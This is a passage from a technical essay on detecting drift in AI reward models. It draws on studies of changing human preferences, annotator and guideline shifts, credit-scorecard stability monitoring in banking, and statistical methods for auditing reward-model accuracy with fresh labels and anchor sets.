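None of these ratings measures preference change alone, because people rated new conversations each time. PAIR's users wrote shorter messages as the days passed, and several learned how to get what they wanted from it. One said she couldn't tell whether the system had improved or she had become better at using it. If she had compared the same two answers in both weeks, her labels might not have changed.

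*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested whether contact with AI changes what people want from it. Participants were randomly assigned to versions of a chatbot that differed in how strongly they tried to form a relationship with the user. One sign of attachment was whether people said goodbye. The strength of the chatbot's relationship-seeking affected this after repeated conversations but not after a single one, so a one-off test would have missed the effect.

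People in the repeated-exposure study also ended up wanting more future AI companionship than people in the single-exposure study. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a narrower result from two experiments with random assignment. People who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts. To find out, the researchers worked with OpenAI on a study that randomly assigned people to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with an AI every day for a month.

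People can come to want more conversations with an AI without changing which answers they prefer. The most direct effect on a reward model would be prompt shift, as users bring more personal matters to the assistant. People who come to want companionship will probably also start to prefer warmer answers, but a developer would have to show them the same pairs of answers at different times to find out.

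Votes on public leaderboards, where visitors have been choosing between two chatbots' answers since 2023, do not fill this gap. The visitors, their prompts and the chatbots have all changed over that time, and the same pair of answers hardly ever comes up twice. A trend in the votes, for example towards shorter answers, could come from any of these changes.

### When the annotators or the instructions change

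Labels can change a lot without anyone changing their mind. In the third round of labelling for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two who had worked on earlier rounds. The new annotator found stigma in 67% of the items, while the other two found it in 30% and 25%. Including the new annotator raised that round's average from 27% to 40%. Anyone who looked only at the averages might have concluded that people had become more sensitive to stigma.

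Screening out unreliable annotators also changes who is labelling. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Random answers may explain some of this, since they pull an average towards the middle of the scale. Either way, a company that tightens its attention checks between two rounds could see harm ratings rise even though the prompts had not become more harmful.

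Matching the two groups of annotators on age or politics wouldn't prevent this, because such traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Comparing the labels of people who took part in both rounds is safer.

A developer can also change labels overnight by rewriting its labelling guidelines. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitated such a rewrite with an AI judge. It kept the same model and 0-to-4 scale, but told the judge to reserve 4 for flawless work and to choose the lower score whenever it was torn between two. Suppose the judge had been torn between adjacent scores on 30% of answers and had chosen the higher one half the time. The rule about ties alone would then lower the average score by 0.15 as soon as it took effect.

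If annotators become equally strict about both answers in a pair, their preference labels may not change, because both answers lose marks. New rules about content disrupt the labels more. If new guidelines tell annotators to stop rewarding warnings that nobody asked for, many who preferred the carpet answer with the bleach warning may switch to the one-liner the next day. Many of the old labels are then wrong by the developer's new standard, even though the public's preferences haven't changed. Unless the developer records which version of the guidelines applied to each label, nobody will later be able to distinguish this from a change in people's preferences.

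### Attitudes over years

Some preference labels depend on moral or political views, which surveys have tracked for decades. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with the answers they had given months earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a warning about preference labels on contested subjects, although they accept that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than stating an opinion on an abstract issue.

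In 2020, Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey tested whether changes in people's survey answers last. They used data from the General Social Survey, which had interviewed the same Americans three times at two-year intervals. If people make lasting changes to their views, their answers should differ more from their first ones after four years than after two. The longer gap should make little difference if people hold settled views but answer inconsistently. Answers to most of the questions fit the settled pattern better.

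Opinion across a whole country can still change a lot. In Gallup's polls, Americans' support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, or about 1.7 points a year. By contrast, the share who told Gallup that abortion should be legal only under certain circumstances was just over half in both 1975 and 2019.

A national trend can come from people changing their minds or from younger people replacing older ones. As a rough estimate, if 2% of adults are new each year and they are 40 points more supportive of same-sex marriage than the people they replace, replacement adds 0.8 points a year, about half of the observed rise. To explain all of it, the newcomers would have to be 85 points more supportive, which isn't believable. Many people must have changed their minds, even though most attitudes don't change this way.

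If people's choices between two AI answers on such a subject changed at the same rate, a pair that split 69 to 31 would take about 11 years to become even. A reward model that always chose the originally favoured answer would lose 1.7 percentage points of accuracy a year on such pairs. A single new annotator shifted the stigma labels by more than seven times that amount in one round.

A change that slow is also hard to detect. If noise alone changes 32% of repeated labels, it takes more than 4,000 repeated labels before one year's shift equals the usual margin of error.

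Tastes in style may well change faster than views on marriage. People have had only a few years to get used to chatbots, and a phrase that seemed charming at first can become irritating after a hundred conversations. But there is no good estimate of how fast these tastes change. No published study appears to have had the same people label the same pairs of AI answers again after several months. The retest after three days came too soon to measure anything but noise. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) tested a training method that accounts for changing preferences, but it used simulated changes.

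A study to fill this gap would be simple enough. The same people would label the same pairs at the start, after three weeks and after a year, under the same guidelines. Suppose that 32% of labels differ after three weeks, with no real change yet, and that a share c of people have reversed their preference by the end of the year. With the same one-in-five noise, a person whose preference has reversed gives two different labels 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The expected disagreement after a year is then

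0.32 × (1 − c) + 0.68 × c

If disagreement rose only four points, to 36%, c would be about 0.11, meaning that about one person in nine had changed their mind.

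## How banks monitor credit scorecards, and what carries over

Banks use credit scorecards to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and the predictions get worse as applicants and the economy change. Banks have worked on this problem for decades, though their routine for dealing with it has well-documented faults. Some parts of the routine suit reward models unchanged, but others would mislead reward model developers.

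### What a scorecard is

A scorecard gives an applicant points for facts such as income or the number of recent credit enquiries, and adds them up. A higher total usually means a lower chance of default. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) defines default as missing three payments in a 12-month cycle.

A bank calculates a scorecard's points from the records of past customers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 past customers defaulted. Of the 300 renters, 60 defaulted, so renters make up 60% of the defaulters but only 26.7% of the people who repaid. The "weight of evidence" for renting is the logarithm of the second share divided by the first, ln(0.267/0.6) = −0.81. The overall odds of repaying are 9 to 1, which has a logarithm of 2.20. Adding −0.81 gives 1.39, the logarithm of 4, so the odds for renters are 4 to 1, which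 matches their record of 240 repaid and 60 defaulted. To combine many such inputs, the bank fits a logistic regression, which weights the evidence from each and adds it up.

This is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model, but a scorecard applies it to one applicant at a time and not to the difference between two. The bank then accepts applicants who score above a cut-off. Each bank sets the cut-off to suit its own appetite for risk, according to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007). (The FDIC, or Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, is one of the US agencies that supervise banks.)

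### The monitoring routine

A bank can't check a new scorecard's predictions straight away. If it accepts 100 customers with an average predicted default rate of 5%, it has to wait 12 months to see whether about five of them default. Even then, chance alone can easily produce anything from one to nine defaults. While it waits, the bank checks whether its applicants still resemble the people whose data it used to build the scorecard.

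| Check | What the bank compares | When it can do so |
|---|---|---|
| Population stability | applicants' scores now and at development | at once |
| Characteristic analysis | each input now and at development | at once |
| Discrimination | scores of people who repaid and people who defaulted | once loans mature |
| Accuracy | predicted and actual default rates | once loans mature |

*RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024), from Fair4All Finance, a British non-profit that works on access to affordable credit, gives worked examples of discrimination, accuracy and stability. It also covers early performance, input-level monitoring and tolerances.

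Discrimination means ranking power. One common measure is the Gini coefficient. Pick a person who repaid and a person who defaulted at random, and let s be the chance that the one who repaid had the higher score. Then

Gini = 2s − 1

A scorecard that ranks 75% of such pairs correctly has a Gini of 0.5, and one that ranks them at random has a Gini of 0. Developers measure a reward model's accuracy on labelled pairs in a similar way, and 80% accuracy would correspond to a Gini of 0.6. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of defaulters who fall below that score and the share of people who repaid who do. If 60% of defaulters and 20% of the people who repaid score below 200, and no other score gives a wider gap, the statistic is 40 percentage points.

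Good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. In a recession, default rates could double at every score. The scorecard would still rank applicants in the right order, but the bank would be charging them too little.

### The population stability index

The usual measure of stability is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides the scores into bands, records what share of applicants fell into each at development, and compares that with the share now:

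PSI = sum over bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name "population stability index" (PSI) and its usual thresholds to a 1994 book by E. M. Lewis. A PSI below 0.10 means no action is needed, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the bank has to rebuild the scorecard.

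Suppose a bank chose five bands that each held 20% of applicants at development, and the shares have since changed:

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 12% | −0.08 | −0.511 | 0.041 |
| Second | 20% | 16% | −0.04 | −0.223 | 0.009 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 24% | +0.04 | 0.182 | 0.007 |
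| Highest | 20% | 28% | +0.08 | 0.336 | 0.027 |

The PSI is 0.084, so the population counts as stable, although the lowest band has lost 40% of its share and the highest has gained 40%. No band's contribution can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a loss in one band can't cancel a gain in another. The PSI also equals the KL divergence from the old shares to the new ones plus the KL divergence in the opposite direction, here 0.041 + 0.043.

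The result depends heavily on the baseline. If this shift happened in equal steps over eight months, a bank that compared each month with the one before would get a PSI of about 0.001 every time and might never notice. Comparing each month with the development sample avoids this problem. Ketchbrook Analytics' *Ongoing Monitoring*, a guide to a scorecard software package, recommends looking at several time windows.

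Characteristic analysis makes similar comparisons for each input, because shifts in the inputs can offset one another in the total score. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated offsetting shifts with 10,000 customers. The share with no recent credit enquiries rose from 30% to 40%, which lowered risk, and the share with no credit cards elsewhere fell from 50% to 30%, which raised it. The PSIs of these two inputs were 0.095 and 0.205, but the PSI of the predicted-risk groups was only 0.019. The average predicted default rate fell only slightly, from 9.92% to 9.69%.

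Small shifts in several inputs can also add up. In another simulation, du Pisanie and colleagues moved six inputs by five percentage points each. None of the six had a PSI above 0.025, so all counted as stable, but the average predicted default rate rose to 10.67%, which is 75 more predicted defaults per 10,000 customers.

### What is wrong with the thresholds

A PSI of 0.084 can be weak or overwhelming evidence of a shift, depending on the number of applicants. The chi-square statistic, a standard measure of whether counts differ from what chance would produce, takes this into account:

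chi-square = n × sum over bands of (actual share − expected share)² / expected share

In the example the sum is 0.08, so with 100 applicants chi-square is 8. If the true shares were still 20% each, a value at least that high would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the shares have changed. With 10,000 applicants chi-square is 800, which would almost never occur by chance. The PSI is 0.084 in both cases.

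Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, object that banks use the thresholds without regard to the rates of false alarms and missed shifts. With a fixed baseline, n × PSI behaves much like chi-square, where n is the number of applicants in the sample, so banks can calculate how high the PSI would go by chance. In simulations with an unchanged population, du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, found that n × PSI stayed below 9.5 in 95% of samples with five bands, below 16.9 with ten, and below 30.2 with twenty. For five bands, this means a PSI limit of 0.095 with 100 applicants and 0.00095 with 10,000. As a test for chance variation, the threshold of 0.10 is therefore about right for 100 applicants but about a hundred times too high for 10,000.

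Small samples cause false alarms. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 borrowers in ten bands, with no change in the population, and the PSI still reached 0.25 in 24% of the trials. In one example they report, also with 50 borrowers, moving one person from the lowest band to the next would have raised the PSI from 0.227 to 0.310, changing the recommendation from "investigate" to "rebuild".

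The baseline may also be a sample, which adds noise. If a reward model developer compared 100 new scores with 100 old ones using five bands, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.10 about 29% of the time.

In large samples, false alarms disappear, but real shifts can go unnoticed. Du Pisanie and Visagie drew a million simulated samples at each of four sizes, from 1,000 to a million applicants, and the PSI never reached 0.10 by chance. In one comparison by Potgieter and colleagues, with 10,000 borrowers in 20 bands, the PSI was only 0.106 even though two bands had each lost about two thirds of their expected borrowers.

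They also count it as a failure that, with 500 borrowers and a true PSI of 0.1, the measured value almost never reaches 0.25. That seems unfair, because a bank that has decided to rebuild at 0.25 shouldn't rebuild at 0.1, and a larger sample rightly makes that mistake less likely. The real problem is that nobody has shown that 0.25 is the right threshold for rebuilding a scorecard.

The PSI also depends on the choice of bands. If ten bands each held 10% of applicants at development and now alternate between 5% and 15%, the PSI is 0.275. Merging each neighbouring pair gives five bands that still hold 20% each, so the PSI drops to 0. A band that was empty at development can make the PSI infinite. This happened in one of the simulations by du Pisanie and colleagues, where a few customers fell into such a band even though the input hadn't changed.

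Replacing the thresholds with a significance test creates the opposite problem in large samples, because the test detects real changes that are too small to matter to a bank. Du Pisanie and Visagie found that with 100,000 applicants, a test at the 1% level almost always rejected stability when ten bands had moved from 10% each to 9.9% and 10.1% in alternate bands, a change no bank would rebuild a scorecard over.

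Du Pisanie and Visagie therefore propose choosing a tolerance in advance, such as 20% of each band's expected share, and testing whether any band has moved further than that. In the example with 10,000 applicants, the outer bands have moved by 40%, so the population fails this test even though its PSI is below 0.10. Du Pisanie and colleagues also suggest reporting how much the two sets of shares overlap (88% here), a figure that managers can understand without knowing what a p-value is.

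Potgieter and colleagues' alternative also includes a tolerance, but they recommend shrinking it as the sample grows. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 bands, it is only 0.15 percentage points. One comparison was rated red, the signal to rebuild, even though every band held between 4.4% and 5.7% of borrowers against an expected 5%. This largely brings back the problem of small shifts triggering alarms in large samples, so a tolerance based on the consequences of being wrong seems better.

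None of these measures shows how much a shift affects the scorecard's predictions, as du Pisanie and colleagues acknowledge. They also miss any change in the risk attached to a given score. If a downturn makes everyone more likely to default but the same kinds of people apply, every score band keeps its share of applicants and the PSI stays at 0. A developer who looked only at the distribution of prompts, answers or scores would likewise miss a change in human preferences.

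### Recalibrating or rebuilding

A bank whose scorecard has deteriorated can recalibrate it, which means adjusting how scores translate into decisions, or rebuild it from newer data. Jung, Thomas and So, in *When to Rebuild or When to Recalibrate Scorecards*, describe a scorecard's state with three numbers, a, b and the cut-off c:

ln(odds of repaying) = a + b × score, with applicants accepted above c

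Suppose b is 0.0269 and a falls by 0.5, so that people at every score are riskier by the same factor. The bank can easily correct for this by raising the cut-off by 0.5/0.0269, or about 19 points. Customers who just reach the cut-off will then be as safe as before. But if b falls, the score separates good borrowers from bad ones less well, and changing the cut-off can't fix that.

Jung and colleagues measured both numbers for two million credit cards from January 2002 to December 2003. The slope b fell from 0.0269 to 0.0103, losing about half of its original value in the first 11 months. An extra 100 points multiplied the odds of repaying by 14.7 at the start and by 2.8 at the end. Over the same period, a rose from −1.47 to 3.14. The fitted lines imply that the rate of bad accounts at a score of 150 fell from 7.2% to 0.9%, so a bank that watched only total defaults might have seen an improvement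 while its scorecard lost most of its ranking power. These figures come from a single portfolio and don't establish how quickly scorecards typically age.

They then calculated the most profitable action in each combination of a, b and c, under 21 sets of costs. Rebuilding was best in 28% to 32% of the combinations when it cost 30 times as much as recalibrating, and in 14% to 25% when it cost 180 times as much. Recalibrating was best in most of the rest, and doing nothing in only about 2%. The calculation covers every possible cut-off, and most of them are wrong to begin with, so the 2% doesn't mean that banks should constantly adjust their scorecards.

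The resulting policy is to rebuild the scorecard once a or b drops below its limit, which depends on the value of the other. A good cut-off also accounts for how the scorecard is likely to change. If applicants are becoming safer each month and the bank plans to keep the same cut-off for a while, it can profit from accepting people who are slightly unprofitable today.

Waiting too long to rebuild a scorecard can be expensive. Jung and colleagues list neglected scorecards as one cause of the subprime mortgage crisis. They say credit-bureau scorecards aged between 2001 and 2006, and nobody rebuilt them until 2008.

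Unlike a credit scorecard, a reward model can't be corrected by shifting or rescaling its scores. Only the gap between two scores counts, so a constant added to every score cancels out. Multiplying every score by a positive number changes the size of the gap but not which answer scores higher. In the carpet example, where the gap was +0.8 and should have become −0.41, halving every score reduces the gap to +0.4, so the reward model is less confident but still scores the wrong answer higher.

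Rescaling can still make predicted probabilities match how often people agree, and halving the scores has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty. Adding a constant matters if the developer compares scores with a fixed number, for instance to discard training examples that score below zero. But to correct the ranking, a developer has to treat some answers differently from others, for example by subtracting points for unrequested warnings or by retraining on new labels.

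### Outcomes that come late or never

Banks don't learn whether the applicants they reject would have repaid. Suppose a scorecard predicts that 20% of people just below the cut-off would default, but the true figure has fallen to 8%. The bank goes on rejecting them, so it can't discover the error from its own loan records. This also affects the scorecard's Gini coefficient, because the bank can calculate it only for accepted applicants, whose scores cover a narrower range.

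One solution is to accept a few applicants at random from those the bank would otherwise reject. If a default costs ten times what a good customer earns the bank, lending to 100 of these applicants is profitable when 8 default, because the bank earns 92 times its profit from one good customer and loses 80 times that amount. When 20 default, it earns 80 and loses 200. The bank risks that net loss of 120 to learn how often these applicants default. Banks can also look up how rejected applicants behaved with other lenders, or estimate their behavior from similar applicants they accepted. This estimate assumes that the two groups behave alike, which is what the bank wants to test.

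A reward model's developer can get missing labels much more easily than a bank can. When the reward model picks the best of 16 answers, annotators can still judge any of the other 15 the same day, for the same price. The developer can also generate kinds of answers that the policy has stopped writing. Banks use the PSI partly because they can't observe defaults sooner, so reward-model teams have less reason to rely on it.

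The bank's data are more reliable once they arrive, though, because its records show whether someone missed three payments. A developer can get preference labels quickly but needs more of them because they are noisy.

### US guidance in 2026

For 15 years, the main US guidance on these matters was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026, these two agencies and the FDIC issued new guidance. The Federal Reserve's accompanying letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, supersedes SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds that agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

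The revised guidance is looser than many readers of SR 11-7 might expect. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. According to FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), failing to follow it will not, by itself, lead to supervisory criticism. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no PSI threshold and no fixed interval for validation. When a model's performance departs meaningfully from expectations, banks "generally consider whether model adjustments, recalibration, or redevelopment are warranted".

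Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope. It covers non-generative AI models, so a bank that trained its own chatbot could argue either way about whether a reward model that outputs only a score is covered. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a separate framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), that framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. AI developers that aren't banks fall under neither document, but they can use the methods.

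### What to borrow from banks

The simplest practice to copy is keeping a baseline. When developers build a reward model, they can store a sample of the prompts, answers and labels, along with the model's scores and the labelling guidelines used at the time. Later comparisons should use this sample as well as last month's, for the same reason that a bank compares with its development sample.

Another practice that carries over is deciding in advance which results will lead to which actions. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to explain away a bad result when retraining would delay a release. The developer should base the limits on how large a loss of accuracy would matter, rather than copying 0.10 and 0.25 from banking, and then collect enough data to distinguish a loss of that size from noise.

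Banks also have models reviewed by people who did not develop them. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge" and asks for reviewers with enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. The last requirement may be the hardest for an AI company to meet. Finding that a reward model is out of date is of little use if the company won't delay a training run to fix it.

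Such reviewers can compare the current model with a challenger, a second model, usually built on newer data, that scores the same cases without affecting any decisions. A developer could train a challenger reward model on recent labels, run both models on 1,000 pairs of answers, and pay for new labels only where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 120 pairs, and annotators side with the challenger on 75 and with the current model on 45. The challenger is then more accurate by 30 pairs in 1,000, or three percentage points. The other 880 pairs don't affect this difference, because both models are right or both are wrong on each of them. If the two models were equally good, a lead of 30 or more in either direction would occur less than 1% of the time. But the comparison can't reveal errors that both models make.

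The biggest difference from banking is how strongly a policy optimizes against its reward model. Some borrowers try to improve their scores, for example by paying off a card before applying for a mortgage, but they apply only occasionally and can't see how each change affects their score. A policy can have thousands of answers scored at every training step, and it adjusts to the results each time. A stable distribution of scores is therefore mildly reassuring for a bank, but a reward model's scores are supposed to rise during training, so a PSI calculated on them can't distinguish better answers from overrated ones.

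Banks face a mild version of the selection problem, because they are more likely to accept applicants whose scores are too high. But accepting them doesn't make the next month's applicants any more overrated.

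## Measuring lost accuracy with fresh human labels

The most direct test of a reward model is to have people compare pairs of the current policy's answers and measure how often the reward model agrees with them. Low agreement doesn't prove drift, because the answers in some pairs are hard to tell apart. A developer who finds drift still needs to know the cause, because it determines whether the old labels are still correct.

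### An audit step by step

The developer draws a random sample of recent user requests and has the current policy write two answers to each, using the same sampling settings as in training. Pairs from an older policy would test the reward model on the wrong answers. Raychev and colleagues point out that the pairs that matter for training come from the policy as it changes, and that two judges with the same average error can push the policy in different directions if they err on different pairs.

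Several people then judge each pair independently, without seeing the reward model's scores and with the two answers in random order. They follow the guidelines that applied to the reward model's training data. If the company has since rewritten those guidelines, labels made under the new version instead measure how far the reward model is from what the company now wants.

The developer computes two figures from the same labels. The reward model's accuracy is the share of labels that favour the answer it scored higher. Human agreement is how often two judges comparing the same answers pick the same one. Suppose three judges choose A, A and B, and the reward model scores A higher. Its accuracy on this item is two in three. Only one of the three possible pairs of judges agrees, so human agreement is one in three. The developer averages each figure over all the items.

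### Why accuracy alone misleads

As a policy improves, its answers tend to become more alike in quality, and accuracy falls even if the reward model is as good as ever. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open chat models, gives figures for this. Annotators recorded how much better the preferred answer was, and the helpfulness reward model's accuracy depended heavily on their rating:

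| Annotator's rating of the preferred answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

The share of pairs in the last category grew over successive batches as the chat models improved. Suppose the four categories start at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the pairs and end at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Overall accuracy then falls from 70% to 62%, even though the reward model's accuracy within each category hasn't changed.

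Human agreement helps to identify this kind of fall, because people also disagree more about close pairs. It isn't a ceiling, though. On the carpet question, where people split 69 to 31, two random judges agree only 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²), but a reward model that always favours the popular answer matches 69% of labels. If a is the agreement between two judges, a perfect reward model would match individual labels at a rate somewhere between

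a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The upper end applies if people disagree equally about every pair, and the lower end applies if they are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

Suppose a reward model matches 58% of fresh labels. If human agreement is 64%, a perfect model would score between 64% and 76%, so this one is at least 6 points short. If human agreement is only 55%, a perfect model would score between 55% and 66%, so this one might be close to perfect.

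*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides a formal test for this comparison. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that annotator better matches the others. The test requires the same annotators to label every item, which large labelling projects rarely manage. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and recalculates how well the three labels agree. It repeats this on many resampled versions of the data. The model passes if the test rules out, at the 5% significance level, that the swap increases disagreement by more than 10%.

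They wrote the test for language models that label data, but it should also work for a reward model if the answer it scores higher is treated as its label. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. For a choice between two answers in random order, alpha is roughly 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate, so 64% agreement corresponds to 0.28. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between model answers, alpha among the human labelers was 0.28. Swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, and swapping in the much smaller Qwen3-8B lowered it to 0.19.

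About 100 items are often enough, although two-way choices need more. The test is unreliable when people barely agree, because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human alpha dropped below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and alpha was lower than that in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs. If a developer's policy now writes very similar answers, human agreement may also be too low for a pass to mean much.

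### Anchor sets and the cause of a fall

An anchor set is a fixed set of answer pairs that people relabel at intervals. The answers stay the same, so if the labels change by more than chance would explain, either the people or their instructions have changed.

School examiners have long used the same method. At NAEP, the US national school assessment, a second scorer re-marks between 5% and 25% of responses to measure how well the current scorers agree. Current scorers also mark responses from an earlier assessment, and the organisers compare these marks with the original ones. NCES, the agency in charge, still lists this "trend scoring" as the last of its five stages. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes the aim as finding out whether scorers have become more lenient or stricter.

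A reward model's developer can make both comparisons. Suppose two judges in the same round agree on 66% of the anchor pairs, and a judge from this round agrees with one from last year on 63%. The formula for the year-long relabelling study, with 34% and 66% in place of 32% and 68%, then implies that preferences have reversed on roughly one pair in eleven. The calculation doesn't use the reward model, so it can show that preferences have changed even if the model's accuracy stays level because some preferences moved towards its scores and others moved away.

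To find out how much accuracy each cause has cost, the developer mixes anchor pairs with new pairs in the same labelling sessions, so that the same people judge both under the same guidelines. The results might look like this:

| Answer pairs | Labels | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 72% |
| Old | New | 70% |
| New | New | 58% |

Preference change accounts for at most two of the 14 lost points, assuming the judges come from the same pool as before. The other 12 appeared when the pairs changed. Some of those 12 could be due to the responses in the new pairs being closer in quality, but if human agreement is 66% on the old pairs and 64% on the new ones, that probably explains only about two points. If the middle figure had been 60%, most of the loss would have come from people changing their judgements.

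The remaining loss could come from output shift or prompt shift. To separate them, the developer can have the current policy answer the old prompts. If the reward model is 62% accurate on those answers, the new answers account for eight points of the loss and the new prompts for the other four. Changing the prompts first may give a different split, and it requires a saved copy of the old policy to answer the new prompts.

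Keeping only the anchor pairs on which three original judges agreed, because their labels look most reliable, can make a reward model seem to lose accuracy even when preferences haven't changed. Suppose people split 69 to 31 on every pair, and the reward model always favours the popular answer. On the unanimous pairs, it matches 92% of the old labels, because three judges rarely all choose the unpopular answer. When new judges label the same pairs, it matches 69%. Accuracy seems to have fallen by 23 points, though nobody has changed their mind. With randomly chosen pairs, both figures would be 69%. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, found a related problem in exam marking, where the way of sampling papers for rescoring can make the usual agreement statistics misleading. Reweighting the results corrects the expected values of these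 statistics, but the usual significance tests may still not apply.

Anchor pairs must also stay out of the training data. A reward model trained on them will have fitted some of the noise in the old labels, so its accuracy will drop on any fresh set of labels.

### How many pairs to label

An audit that is too small can miss a serious loss. To compare accuracy on two separate sets of pairs, with one label each, the number needed in each set is about

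n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

where p is the old accuracy and q is the lower accuracy the developer wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. A fall from 72% to 67% takes about 1,330 pairs per set, and a fall to 62% takes about 340. Halving the fall roughly quadruples the work. The *Llama 2* team held out 1,000 labelled examples from each batch, and two sets of that size would reliably reveal a fall of about six points. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides a free software library for such calculations.

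Relabelling an anchor set takes fewer pairs because it compares two labels for the same pair. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain "free" when two models answer the same questions, and the reasoning carries over to two rounds of labels. If 34% of labels differ between rounds, as 66% agreement would produce without any change in preferences, detecting a five-point fall in accuracy takes about 1,060 anchor pairs.

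Reliably detecting the two-point fall in the example would take about 6,700 anchor pairs. With 1,000, a fall from 72% to 70% might mean that the reward model now disagrees with the label on 180 pairs where it used to agree, and agrees on 160 where it used to disagree. By McNemar's test, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 or more about 30% of the time. The developer can therefore be confident about the 12-point loss on new pairs, but shouldn't conclude from the anchor pairs that preferences have changed.

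These numbers are correct only if every pair is independent, but several pairs often come from the same conversation. If each conversation supplies four pairs, and the correlation between the reward model's successes on them is 0.3, the developer needs 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as many pairs, or about 2,500 instead of 1,330. Miller found a much larger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The true standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent, so achieving the calculated precision would take nine times as many questions.

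Splitting the results by topic also makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests 20 topics separately at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Chandrahas's library includes standard corrections for this.

### How many judges per pair

Researchers disagree about whether to spend a labelling budget on more items or on more judges for each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating per document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for the same budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible.

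For average accuracy, the arithmetic favours more pairs. With N pairs and K judges per pair, the variance of the measured accuracy is

(variance between pairs + variance between judges / K) / N

If the total number of labels (N pairs × K judges per pair) is fixed, a larger K always makes a fall in accuracy harder to detect. At 66% human agreement, detecting the fall from 72% to 67% with three judges per pair would take about 615 pairs per set, or 1,845 labels, compared with 1,330 with one judge per pair. But single labels can't measure human agreement, and without that measurement the developer can't tell whether accuracy fell because the pairs were closer in quality or because of drift. The extra 39% of labels therefore seems worth collecting. Giving three judges only a random subset of the pairs would require fewer labels.

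The raters are also a sample. If only three people label 1,000 pairs each, their shared habits can look like a trend. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that a significant result needed a larger budget once the analysis accounted for the same raters working on many items. The best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

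Nie and colleagues tested at Meta how much difference unanimous labels make. Three annotators judged each of a set of response pairs from user traffic. The researchers then trained reward models on three versions of the labels: only the pairs with unanimous labels, all the labels including contradictory ones, or one randomly chosen label per pair. They tested each model against single labels and against unanimous ones. The figures below are for reward models that score each response separately:

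| Training labels | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None from this set | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One at random | 60.2% | 71.0% |

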